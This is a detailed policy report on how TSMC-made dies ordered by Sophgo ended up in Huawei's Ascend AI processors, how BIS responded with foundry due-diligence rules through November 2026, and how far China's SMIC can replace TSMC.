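A foundry can refuse a listed company such as Cambricon only if it knows who is behind the order. In October 2024, four years after TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, news reports said a laboratory had found a TSMC-made die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor. TSMC had apparently made the die for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that was not on the Entity List. Published estimates of the number of these dies Huawei obtained range from more than 2 million to nearly 3 million.

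### The teardown and TSMC's notice

In mid-October 2024 the American news site The Information reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether TSMC had made phone or AI chips for Huawei. According to the Taipei Times, TSMC replied that it had a "robust and comprehensive" compliance system and would contact customers and regulators if it saw signs of a problem.

The physical evidence became public on October 22, when Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported that TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, had opened at least one of Huawei's best AI accelerators and found that TSMC had made the 910B chip inside. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous because TechInsights had not published its report. TechInsights (2025) later confirmed that it had analyzed the 910B's die in 2024, but its short public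 note does not name the foundry.

The finding surprised observers, who had assumed that SMIC made the 910B. The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, for example, had attributed the die in its photographs to SMIC.

TSMC did not dispute the finding. Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* says, citing Reuters, that TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, which had ordered a chip that reportedly "matched" the one in the teardown. In its annual report for 2024, TSMC says that in October of that year it told the American and Taiwanese authorities that one type of chip it had made for a customer "might have been diverted to a restricted entity" or built into that entity's product. The report does not name Sophgo or Huawei.

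In 2025 TechInsights took apart the next model, the Ascend 910C, and again found a TSMC die. According to the technology site Notebookcheck, TSMC responded that it was the same die "analyzed by this organization in October 2024" and not a newer one. Huawei was evidently still using up a stock of these dies.

### How firm is the link between Sophgo and Huawei?

Sophgo has ties to Bitmain, a Chinese maker of bitcoin-mining machines. Sophgo said on its website that it had never had a direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. According to TrendForce's *Huawei's Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024), industry sources told the Taiwanese outlet TechNews that Huawei was using companies like Sophgo as proxies to order chips.

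The denial is hard to reconcile with press reports that the die Sophgo ordered from TSMC matches the one in Huawei's 910B. If a middleman had resold Sophgo's own chips, Huawei would have received a Sophgo design. The 910B is Huawei's design, so an innocent explanation has to account for how that design got into Sophgo's order as well as how the dies got to Huawei. This reasoning depends on the match being as close as the reports suggest, and nobody has published the comparison.

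On January 15, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security put Sophgo and companies linked to it on the Entity List. They were among 16 organizations, 14 in China and two in Singapore, named in the bureau's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025). According to the law firm Thompson Hine's summary of the grounds, the 16 had contributed to advanced chips that further China's weapons and surveillance programs, supplied Chinese public security bodies, and posed "a risk of diversion to Huawei". That wording does not amount to an accusation that Sophgo had already diverted chips.

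John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, wrote to BIS that Sophgo was Huawei's "front company" and that Huawei had used it to obtain millions of dies from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 (House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026)). An unnamed Taiwanese official told the New York Times that the chips had ended up with Huawei.

TSMC admits that it made the die and that a customer's chip may have been diverted. US and Taiwanese officials say Huawei received the chips, and Sophgo denies any dealings with Huawei. Nobody has publicly explained who arranged the orders, who paid for the wafers, or how the dies got from TSMC to Huawei.

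### Two million dies or three?

The lowest estimate comes from government officials, who told the Washington think tank CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them. CSIS published the figure in March 2025, with the caution "if true", in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. A month later Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips matching Sophgo's design and that they had likely ended up with Huawei (Claims Journal, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*, 2025). The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated more than 2.9 million from its own supply-chain research (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, 2025).

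The research institute Epoch AI says Huawei bought roughly $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through Sophgo in 2024. It also puts the area of each 910C die at about 665 square millimeters. A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 80 dies of that size. If TSMC charged $10,000 a wafer, which is only an assumption, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers with about 4 million dies on them, including defective ones.

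| Estimate | Basis | Share of dies that must work, at $10,000 a wafer |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2 million (CSIS) | Unnamed government officials | 50% |
| Nearly 3 million (Heim) | Researcher's estimate | Nearly 75% |
| More than 2.9 million (Patel and colleagues) | Supply-chain research | 73% |

All three shares are plausible for a very large die on a process that TSMC had been running for years, so the counts and the dollar figure are compatible, but the check cannot show which estimate is right. The numbers may also measure slightly different things, since Epoch AI dates the purchases to 2024 while Moolenaar includes 2023, and "made" may or may not include dies that failed testing.

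The higher estimates may share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues, for instance, both put China's stockpile of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at 13 million stacks. Only the officials' figure is presented as coming from inside a government, but the officials did not explain how they arrived at it.

### From dies to finished processors

An Ascend 910B contains one of these dies and a 910C contains two. Some 910Cs fail when the packaging company joins the dies to each other and to their memory:

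finished 910Cs = dies ÷ 2 × share that survives packaging

Industry sources told CSIS that about 75% survived in early 2025. Epoch AI assumes 80%.

| Working dies | 910Cs if none failed | If 75% survive | If 80% survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1,000,000 | 750,000 | 800,000 |
| 2.9 million | 1,450,000 | about 1,090,000 | 1,160,000 |

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reportedly found that a 910C delivers roughly 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100 when running trained models. By that measure, the dies were equivalent to between 450,000 and 700,000 H100s. DeepSeek found the Ascend chips unattractive for training new models.

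These are upper limits. Huawei also needed enough HBM for every processor, and it put some of the dies into 910Bs, which gave it more processors but less computing power in each.

Huawei got far fewer dies from Chinese foundries than from TSMC, at least in 2024. The Financial Times, citing TrendForce, reported that Huawei made 200,000 910Bs that year and no 910Cs. Even if SMIC had made the die in every 910B, that would be a tenth or less of what TSMC had made. SMIC probably made fewer, since TechInsights found a TSMC die in at least one 910B.

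Patel and colleagues give a higher figure of 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024, most of them 910Bs, with dies from both foundries. Allowing for packaging losses, Huawei would have needed at most about a million dies for these. Even if SMIC had made all of them, which Patel and colleagues do not believe, it would have supplied only half the lowest estimate for TSMC. None of these sources gives a figure for 2023.

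The TSMC dies mattered even more in 2025. Epoch AI's accounts imply that Huawei finished about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs between late 2024 and the end of 2025. Those processors contain 1.52 million dies. If 80% of dies survived, Huawei would have used 1.9 million to make them, which the TSMC stock alone could have covered. Huawei also used dies from SMIC, and in September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC stock to last up to nine more months. They wrote that Huawei's output would have been much lower without it. The diversion therefore gave Huawei roughly two years of supply while SMIC learned to make the same kind of die in volume.

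### What TSMC could have noticed

TSMC could not see who would buy the finished processors, but it had the layout and the order, and both contained warning signs.

One was the size of the die, about 665 square millimeters, which was not far below the practical limit of some 850. The Kirin 9020, a recent Huawei phone processor, measures 137. Under the performance-density limits in force from November 2023, a data-center chip of Sophgo's size falls into the control category for AI chips once its total processing performance reaches 2,128 (665 × 3.2), and into the most restricted level at 3,937 (665 × 5.92). Nvidia's A100, which TSMC also makes at 7 nm, reaches 4,992 on a somewhat larger die. Sophgo's chip could therefore have escaped the category only if it had less than half the A100's computing power or was not for data centers. What Sophgo told TSMC about the chip's performance or purpose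 is not public.

Die area was less telling for earlier orders, when the transfer-rate test still applied.

TSMC could also have counted the transistors. Press reports put the 910C at 53 billion, or about 26 billion per die if the figure covers both dies. Biren's BR100 had 77 billion on two dies. A count like this suggests a large processor but is little help in identifying who designed it.

The design's resemblance to the original Ascend 910, which TSMC had made for Huawei before the 2020 cut-off, was a more specific clue. Photographs published by Tom's Hardware show many similarities between the 910 and the 910B, but also significant differences, including fewer cores in the 910B. An engineer looking for Huawei's work might have recognized the design, but TSMC would have had to compare one customer's confidential design with another's, which is not part of the usual design-rule checks.

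The size of the order was arguably the strongest warning. Phytium's business with Alchip in 2020 was worth about $93 million, and Sophgo's orders were worth more than five times that. Cambricon, one of the best-known Chinese designers, made about 128,000 chips and cards in all of 2025. A company ordering millions of large 7 nm dies should have been one of the biggest AI-chip suppliers in China, and TSMC could have asked who Sophgo's customers were.

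TSMC argues in its 2025 annual report that a foundry's place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses its customers' products. This is true, since a foundry can't tell by inspecting a wafer where the customer will send it. But the argument helps TSMC only under the Huawei rule. The performance rule applies whoever the Chinese customer is, so TSMC could have broken it without suspecting Huawei.

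The 2025 report says that export controls often depend on performance characteristics that foundries "may not be able to verify independently". This argument bears on the performance rule and does not appear in the corresponding passage a year earlier. TSMC stopped production for Biren over the same difficulty in 2022, and why it did not do so for Sophgo is unknown. One possible reason is that Biren had advertised its chip as faster than Nvidia's, while whoever was behind Sophgo's order had good reason to keep quiet.

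### The letter of November 2024

Within weeks of the teardown, BIS sent TSMC a letter requiring it to have a license to ship AI chips at 7 nm and below to Chinese customers from November 11, 2024. American law allows BIS to impose such a requirement on a single company by informing it directly, which is much faster than writing a rule for everyone. TSMC told the affected customers that it was suspending their production.

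The letter applied to AI chips by process node, regardless of the performance thresholds, so TSMC no longer had to work out whether a customer was telling the truth about a chip's speed. The letter also hurt Chinese designers that had nothing to do with Huawei, including those whose chips were slow enough to be legal. BIS did not publish a list of these designers, but press reports at the time said that Alibaba and Baidu, which design AI chips for their own data centers, could be hurt, along with a number of startups.

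Phone processors remained outside the restriction. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues noted that TSMC was still making them for the Chinese phone makers Xiaomi and Oppo. They consider this a weakness, because every phone chip TSMC makes for China leaves SMIC with more capacity for AI chips.

A letter to one foundry also does not restrict the others, and a customer that lies about a chip's speed can lie about its purpose too. On January 15, 2025, the day it listed Sophgo, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a general rule for foundries. It presented the rule as a safeguard against diversion to China in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025). Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*, reports that BIS tightened the rule in November 2026, so that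 foundries can no longer rely on the customer's specifications to determine a chip's performance.

Huawei's access to TSMC may not have ended in 2024. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has kept using shell companies to have network switches made there, and that it also obtained a server processor made on TSMC's 5 nm process. They say there is ample evidence that Huawei still uses shell companies, but their article presents little of it. If they are right, the November letter would not have stopped either product from being made, because neither is an AI chip. The older Huawei rule would still cover both, provided that TSMC knew it was supplying Huawei.

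### A possible billion-dollar penalty

In April 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more over its work for Sophgo. One source said the regulations allow a penalty of up to twice the value of the unlawful transactions, according to Taiwan News. Based on Epoch AI's figure of $500 million for the wafers, the maximum would be $1 billion. Taiwan's economy minister said at the time that the government had received no official notice of a fine, according to the trade news site TelecomLead.

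A billion dollars would be more than three times as much as BIS has collected in any comparable case:

- Seagate, an American maker of disk drives, paid $300 million in 2023 over sales to Huawei, as GZERO Media (2024) notes.
- Applied Materials paid $252 million in 2026 for sending SMIC about $126 million worth of chipmaking equipment. The law firm Fenwick describes this as the legal maximum and the second-highest penalty in BIS's history.
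- Bosch, the German engineering company, agreed in June 2026 to pay $36 million for shipping sensors and software to Huawei and its affiliates over four years (Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026)).

The Applied Materials case shows that BIS is willing to demand the full amount from a major supplier. But TSMC reported the suspected diversion and stopped the shipments, and BIS normally treats voluntary disclosure as a reason for a lower penalty. It matters whether TSMC gave notice before the investigation began, but public accounts leave this unclear, since both the notice and the first report of an investigation date from October 2024. BIS would also have to decide what TSMC "knew", and the size of the die and of the order would count against TSMC.

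TSMC says in its 2025 annual report, published in spring 2026, that it is still cooperating with the authorities' requests for information and documents. It lists a patent dispute as its only material legal proceeding and warns that it could yet be found to have violated export controls. No penalty or settlement appears to have been announced since. Notebookcheck wrote in 2025 that TSMC had already been fined $1 billion, but it seems to have misread the Reuters report.

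## The Foundry Due Diligence Rule, 2025 to 2026

The 2022 performance rule left foundries to find out how fast their customers' chips were, and they learned this mostly from the customers. After dies that TSMC had made for Sophgo turned up in Huawei's AI processors, BIS issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 16, 2025. The rule requires a foundry to assume that any logic chip it makes at 16/14 nm or below is a restricted AI chip, unless BIS trusts the chip's designer or a count shows that the chip has few enough transistors.

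The rule still let designers in China use TSMC for chips below a transistor limit. BIS ended that allowance in November 2026, and within days TSMC and Samsung suspended some shipments to Chinese customers, including phone processors.

### Why BIS stopped relying on data sheets

In October 2023, BIS told foundries that a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM probably needed a license, whatever the customer said about its performance. BIS conceded in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that chips with fewer transistors, which this warning sign did not cover, could also reach the performance threshold. The die in Huawei's Ascend 910B is a likely example, with about 26 billion transistors if press reports are right.

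Packaging created another gap. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors, then pay an OSAT to combine it with others in a package well above the performance threshold, and the foundry would never see the finished product. Even a foundry that did the packaging itself might not know the product's performance, because its contract could forbid it from analyzing the design file, and BIS accepted that performance is hard to judge from such a file.

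BIS therefore based the new rule on the process node and the number of transistors, neither of which depends on how the designer markets the chip. A foundry always knows the node because it runs the process. It can estimate the number of transistors from the size of the dies and ask the OSAT how many dies went into the package. By contrast, when Biren changed its chip's specification, TSMC had to decide whether to believe the new one.

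### The presumption and how to overcome it

A foundry or an OSAT that exports a logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below, or one with non-planar transistors, must presume that the chip belongs to 3A090.a, the most restricted category of AI chips, and that it is designed or marketed for data centers. The second presumption prevents a designer from claiming the 2023 exemption for chips with other uses merely by saying that its chip is not for data centers.

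BIS aimed the presumption at transfers of chips from a foundry to the designer or a packaging company, so it generally doesn't affect companies that export finished computers.

A foundry or OSAT can overcome the presumption if one of these is true:

- The chip's designer is an approved or authorized designer.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries (Country Group D:5, which includes China), and attests that the transistor count of the finished package is below the limit.
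- An OSAT that BIS has approved packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

The limit depends on the year of export and on whether the package contains HBM:

| Year of export | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | Below 30 billion | Below 30 billion |
| 2027 | Below 30 billion | Below 35 billion |
| 2029 and later | Below 30 billion | Below 40 billion |

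The HBM condition therefore makes no difference until 2027. BIS's explanation of the rule gives no separate figure for 2028, so on a literal reading the limit for chips without HBM would drop back to 30 billion that year. This is presumably an oversight.

Overcoming the presumption means that the foundry has enough reason to believe what the designer says about the chip. It does not change the performance thresholds. Nvidia is an approved designer, but its best processors are still 3A090.a chips, so TSMC can't send them to China without a license.

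None of the 24 approved OSATs is headquartered in China. The list includes specialists such as ASE and Amkor, as well as TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which both make and package chips.

### Designers that BIS trusts

BIS started with a list of 33 approved designers. Most are American, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm, Tesla, and defense companies such as Boeing and Raytheon. The foreign companies include MediaTek and Realtek of Taiwan, Infineon of Germany, NXP of the Netherlands, and Sony of Japan. The list has no designers from mainland China or South Korea.

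Other designers can apply, and a committee of several US agencies decides. The committee considers the company's record on export controls, its ability to guard against diversion, its business relationships, and the export controls of its home country. Rejection does not impose a new license requirement on the applicant. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country cannot apply at all. BIS reasoned that they could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information to get advanced chips.

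Vetting every designer in the world would take years, so BIS added the wider category of authorized designers. A company qualifies without individual vetting if it meets these conditions:

- Its headquarters are in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries (A:1 and A:5) that BIS considers reliable on export controls.
- It is not located in Macau or a D:5 country and has no ultimate parent with headquarters there.
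- It agrees to give the foundry certain information, which the foundry passes on to BIS.

According to BIS, designers in these places provide the vast majority of foundries' revenue, so most business could continue without licenses. From April 13, 2026, a designer would keep authorized status only if it had applied for approved status, and then for no more than 180 days after applying.

Foundries report on their authorized designers every quarter. Each report gives the designer's name, address and contact person, and lists the products sold that are, or are presumed to be, 3A090.a chips, with quantities. The first reports were due on May 31, 2025, and covered the three months ending April 30. BIS put the duty on foundries because only a handful can make such chips, while there are far more designers.

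Each report also includes a vetting form. The foundry must check whether the designer is a genuine business and whether any party to the transaction is on a US government screening list. It must also look for warning signs, such as a freight forwarder named as the final destination or a customer who seems to be paying too much, and resolve any it finds before shipping. Overpayment is suspicious because a buyer with no lawful source has good reason to offer more than the market price.

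The reports, however, cover only authorized designers, which are in Taiwan and countries friendly to the United States. Chinese designers that relied on a transistor count did not appear in them, so BIS received regular information on the customers that concerned it less.

The designer route also has no transistor limit. A shell company in Taiwan that hid its Chinese owner could pass as an authorized designer and order a die of any size if it also lied about the chip's performance. For such a customer, the rule relies on the foundry to determine who owns the company rather than how fast the chip is. Foundries are not obviously better at determining ownership, although the vetting form requires them to try.

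### Counting transistors with a ruler

A foundry does not count the transistors in a design. It works out an approximate number for each die:

approximated transistor count = transistor density of the process × die area

The density is the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimeter, whether or not the designer uses all the space. The foundry then adds up the dies in the package.

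Published estimates put TSMC's 7 nm process at around 90 million transistors per square millimeter. At that density, the largest die that stays within the limit measures:

30 billion ÷ 90 million = 333 square millimeters

The table applies the same density to a phone processor as large as Huawei's Kirin 9020 and to the dies in Huawei's Ascend processors.

| Package | Die area, mm² | Approximated count | Below 30 billion? |
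|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 137 | 12 billion | Yes |
| One Ascend-sized die, as in the 910B | 665 | 60 billion | No |
| Two Ascend-sized dies, as in the 910C | 1,330 | 120 billion | No |

The Ascend die reportedly has about 26 billion transistors, so a single die would have passed under an accurate count. The approximated count is more than twice as high because the formula assumes that the designer filled the die as densely as the process allows. By this formula, the die exceeds the limit on any process with more than 45 million transistors per square millimeter, so the exact density hardly matters. If the rule had been in force in 2023, TSMC would have needed a license for Sophgo's order, whatever Sophgo said about the chip.

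Phone processors come closer to the limit of 30 billion transistors on newer nodes, because the newest processes are more than twice as dense as 7 nm. At a density of 219 million transistors per square millimeter, a chip reaches the limit at 137 square millimeters. This is probably why BIS planned to raise the limit in 2027 and again in 2029 for chips without HBM, which phones do not use.

The count is a weaker filter for small, efficient AI chips. Biren's published figures for the BR100, also a 7 nm design, imply a performance density of 15.3. A 330-square-millimeter chip with the same density would have a total processing performance of about 5,000, as much as Nvidia's A100, and an approximated count just under 30 billion. It would legally be a 3A090.a chip, and the designer would have to lie to get it made. But the foundry could truthfully attest that the count was below the limit, which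 is what it needed to proceed. If Biren's figures are right, BIS seems to have been too optimistic in thinking that a chip under the limit was very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip.

A buyer could also mount several such chips on one circuit board, since the count covers only what is inside a single package.

### Eighteen months of legal doubt

The presumption only puts a chip in a category. Another provision determines whether a chip in that category needs a license. BIS had rewritten that provision the same week in the AI Diffusion Rule, one of the last export rules of the Biden administration, and had designed the two rules to work together. The Diffusion Rule required a license to send the most powerful AI chips to any country, with exceptions for low-risk buyers.

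In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and would replace it, but the text stayed in the regulations until November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster says in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that it was unclear in the meantime which parts of the rule remained valid, particularly those that had codified or reinforced earlier guidance.

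A cautious lawyer would have advised a foundry to keep complying with the foundry rule. BIS had not withdrawn it, and had required licenses for AI chips going to China since 2022, well before the Diffusion Rule. A foundry could still have argued that the presumption no longer had much effect, because BIS was not enforcing the license requirement behind it.

BIS itself treated the foundry rule as still in effect. On April 7, 2026, six days before authorized designers' applications were due, it issued *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), which moved the deadline to December 31, 2026. A company that applies on the last day can keep its authorized status until late June 2027.

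The rule remained on the books, but BIS guidance of May 31, 2026, did not end the argument over its enforcement. A Senate letter followed on July 17. In August, Representative Moolenaar, who had called Sophgo a Huawei front company, pressed the government to enforce the rule so that chipmakers would "conduct adequate due diligence on their customers" (Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*).

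Foundries seem to have used the rule's procedures anyway. Until November 2026, TSMC could establish that some Chinese designs fell outside the controls by checking their technical characteristics, according to *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Some Chinese companies also got their chips without a license after an independent packaging and testing company confirmed that the controls did not apply, as Park (a reporter for the Korean news site iNews24) writes in *Samsung and TSMC Halt Some Advanced Chip Shipments to China* (2026). Both practices resemble the attestations in the January 2025 rule. Moolenaar's complaint may therefore have been justified as a criticism of BIS's supervision, even if foundries were following the rule.

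### The routes that closed on November 19, 2026

BIS released a new rule in mid-November 2026, and it took effect when it was published on November 19. It mainly covers remote access to AI chips in overseas data centers. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which is unusual because BIS normally writes its own regulations. The press release did not mention foundries.

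BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes fewer ways to overcome the presumption for designers in places where exports of AI chips require a license. BIS said the change would give the government "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere.

The clearest account of the details comes from Lee, a reporter for the Korean technology newspaper ETNews, in *US Closes the "Fast Track" for AI Chips Routed Through Southeast Asia* (2026). A foundry can no longer overcome the presumption with a transistor count, its own or an approved OSAT's, if the designer is located in one of these places or has an ultimate parent with headquarters there:

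- Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which BIS uses for countries of concern over national security, missile technology and arms embargoes. China and Russia are among them.
- Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS added because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal.

These designers can now overcome the presumption only through approved or authorized status. Location and ownership are separate tests, so a designer in Malaysia with a European parent can no longer use the packaging routes, and neither can a designer in Europe with a Chinese parent.

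| Designer | Approved or authorized status | Transistor count before November 19 | Transistor count from November 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MediaTek, Taiwan | Approved | Available | Available |
| Unlisted Taiwanese designer, no Chinese parent | Authorized; after December 31, 2026, only for 180 days after applying for approval | Available | Available |
| Singaporean designer with a Singaporean parent | Only if BIS approves it | Available | Closed |
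| Designer in Shanghai | Not eligible | Available | Closed |
| Taiwanese subsidiary of a Chinese company | Not eligible | Available | Closed |

The change bases the license requirement on the process node, so a designer in Shanghai now needs a license for every logic chip it orders at 16/14 nm or below, however slow the chip is. Some press reports described this as the end of an exemption for chips with non-AI uses. The January 2025 rule already presumed that logic chips at these nodes were for data centers, but a low transistor count could rebut that presumption.

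Lee says the rule is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia, splitting AI designs into chips with few enough transistors to stay under the limit, and having Korean or Taiwanese foundries make them. That purpose is consistent with the choice of countries and with the weakness of the transistor count as a test for small chips. The rule would not stop a front company in Taiwan or Japan whose true owner remained hidden.

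The rule also formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, which removed most of the legal doubt. The worldwide license requirement is gone, and BIS restored the earlier requirements for the D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries and added the five new ones. The presumption should therefore matter less for an unlisted designer in, say, France that receives its chips at home. It could still matter if the dies go to Malaysia for packaging. BIS kept a license exception for chips sent abroad for development or production, but since January 2025 a 3A090.a chip has qualified only if the designer is approved or authorized.

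BIS gave foundries almost no time to adjust. Morrison Foerster mentions a conditional 30-day clause for shipments already on their way. Wafers take months to make, so orders that foundries had lawfully started in the summer or fall could become unshippable before they were finished.

### TSMC and Samsung stop some shipments

On November 19 the Financial Times reported that TSMC and Samsung had told Chinese customers they were suspending some deliveries until the US government granted licenses. Park, relaying the report, names two of Samsung's Chinese customers, ByteDance and Baidu's AI-chip business, Kunlun. Samsung has not stopped everything it makes for them, and how much it has stopped is unknown.

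TSMC's instructions were to halt affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtained a US license, two people familiar with them told Reuters. Chinese designers could generally still use its 28 nm and 40 nm processes, they said, if their chips had no HBM and needed no advanced packaging. TSMC told Reuters only that it knew of the new regulations, would comply with them as applicable, and did not comment on market rumors.

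The reported limits are stricter than the presumption, which does not cover ordinary 28 nm chips. The HBM condition may come from separate controls on memory that BIS introduced in December 2024. The packaging condition looks more like the kind of caution TSMC showed with Phytium, since a customer could use advanced packaging to combine many modest dies into a powerful processor.

TSMC's guidance also calls for closer checks on where customers operate, who their parent companies and major shareholders are, who packages their chips, and how the chips travel. The checks extend to orders placed through subsidiaries or intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and Southeast Asia. Major shareholders are a wider group than ultimate parents, so TSMC seems to be looking for hidden Chinese ownership that the rule's headquarters test would miss. Faisal (2026), in *TSMC and Samsung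 Pause Chip Shipments to China*, relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had also paused shipments to several non-Chinese designers while it reviewed compliance.

Another source told Reuters that some Chinese AI-chip designers had still been using TSMC's 7 nm process before November 19. This is surprising because BIS's November 2024 letter to TSMC had required a license for AI chips at 7 nm and below. Reuters could not verify how the designers got access. BIS may have granted licenses or exemptions. The January 2025 rule honored exemptions BIS had granted in the previous twelve months from requirements imposed by individual notice, which suggests that there were some. Designers may also have described their products as something other than AI chips. The loss of this access is probably the November rule's most important effect on Chinese AI, but without production figures nobody outside these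 companies can tell how large the effect is.

### Phones, televisions and cars

The new rule is likely to affect many more people in consumer electronics. TSMC makes processors for the phone makers Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo, according to Sputnik, a Russian state outlet that summarized the Financial Times report. The November 2024 letter did not cover these chips. Under the new rule, a processor designed by a Chinese phone maker needs a license, but one it buys from MediaTek or Qualcomm does not fall under the presumption because both are approved designers.

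The difference gives Chinese phone makers a reason to buy chips instead of designing them, at least while licenses are slow. The first Huawei rule left a similar gap in 2020, which BIS soon closed. BIS has less reason to close this one, because the rule is aimed at AI processors, and a phone maker that switches to Qualcomm doesn't undermine that aim.

Morales reports that chips for televisions and cars are also at risk, because the presumption begins at 16 or 14 nm, nodes that are about ten years old. A television processor made at these nodes has far less computing power than a current AI chip, but a foundry that makes one for a Chinese designer can no longer show this without a license.

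An industry source told the Financial Times that Washington would probably license chips for consumer phones, but that waiting for licenses could seriously disrupt production. A phone maker plans a model around one processor and a launch date, so a license that arrives three months late may be of little use. Chinese manufacturers were also already dealing with component shortages and steep increases in memory prices when the rule came.

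### Whether the rule is too broad

Lawyers and manufacturers have complained about the rule. Morrison Foerster says that parts of it surprised industry and will significantly affect many companies. The firm urges chip designers, foundries and OSATs to consider submitting comments, which BIS will accept until January 19, 2027. In South Korea, the worry is lost business. Small designers without approved status had been the main users of the packaging routes, and six of the 24 approved OSATs are Korean: Samsung, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco. Their approval is now worth less because they can no longer use it to clear chips from designers in China, Singapore or the other affected countries.

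The strongest objection to the rule is that it requires licenses for millions of harmless chips in order to catch a few dangerous ones. BIS could not have solved this by keeping the transistor test for Chinese designers and lowering the limit, because no single limit would stop every AI chip covered by 3A090.a and still let through the phone processor in the example above. A 7 nm chip with the performance density that Biren published would enter 3A090.a at a total processing performance of 1,600, which takes about 105 square millimeters of silicon. Its approximated transistor count would be 9.4 billion, fewer than the phone processor's 12 billion.

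BIS had better options than a lower limit if it wanted to spare phones. For instance, it could have exempted chips with an integrated cellular modem or published a list of approved products, because a foundry can recognize a phone processor from its layout more easily than it can measure an AI processor's speed. Designers could imitate exempt chips, but a modem takes up space and serves no purpose in a data center.

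Fast licensing would achieve much the same result. BIS would see each Chinese design before the foundry shipped the chips, which the quarterly reports never allowed, and could approve routine phone and television chips in batches. Fast licensing depends on how many applications BIS staff can process. If licenses for ordinary chips take months, Chinese designers will have a strong reason to move those products to a Chinese foundry too, even though the United States has no particular objection to TSMC making them.

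## Chinese foundries as a substitute for TSMC

Chinese designers that lose access to TSMC have one main alternative, SMIC in Shanghai, which is China's largest foundry and the only one in the country that makes 7 nm chips in quantity. The American rules do lasting harm only if SMIC and a few newer Chinese factories cannot make enough good chips to replace those TSMC would have made.

So far, Chinese foundries can't substitute for TSMC. Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, will probably produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But the Chinese foundry SMIC is much stronger than it was in 2020, and observers disagree about whether the export controls are the reason.

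### From the Entity List to the Kirin 9000S

BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, three months after TSMC's last delivery to Huawei. It cited SMIC's dealings with companies linked to the Chinese military. But it set a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below. Few machines fit that description, because most tools that etch or coat a 7 nm wafer can also process a 28 nm one. In October 2022 BIS restricted equipment for any Chinese factory that makes logic chips at 16/14 nm or below.

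SMIC started shipping 7 nm chips in 2022, four years after TSMC began mass-producing them, according to The Standard's *News of SMICs bid to double 7 nm chip production*. In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro phone. HiSilicon designed its Kirin 9000S processor, and SMIC made it on N+2, its second 7 nm-class process. SemiAnalysis concluded that the fall 2022 restrictions were too weak to stop China from eventually breaking through.

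The Huawei rule applied to this chip too. But SMIC was already on the Entity List, so it probably had less to lose than TSMC by serving Huawei, and it stood to gain a lot of business.

SMIC's best process in mass production is now N+3. Epoch AI puts its density at 113 million transistors per square millimeter, about a quarter more than TSMC's original 7 nm process but only half that of the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its Rubin processors. The next step, N+4, should increase density by about 20% and will probably reach Huawei's AI chips in 2028. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nm before the end of the decade. Huawei hopes to compensate by stacking layers of logic. It reports a 54% gain in density from partial stacking in its 2026 phone processor, but doesn't plan to use the technique in AI processors until 2030.

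Huawei is also building its own chip factories. Patel and colleagues estimate that this network spent $7.3 billion on equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer of chipmaking equipment. Huawei also created a toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues still attributed all of Huawei's high-volume chip production to SMIC, so Huawei's own factories matter more for the next few years than for the chips it has sold so far. A second Chinese foundry, Hua Hong, is reportedly starting 7 nm production, but its first capacity is expected to be enough mainly for small batches, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

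### How to print 7 nm chips without EUV

The light in a lithography machine limits how closely it can place lines on a wafer:

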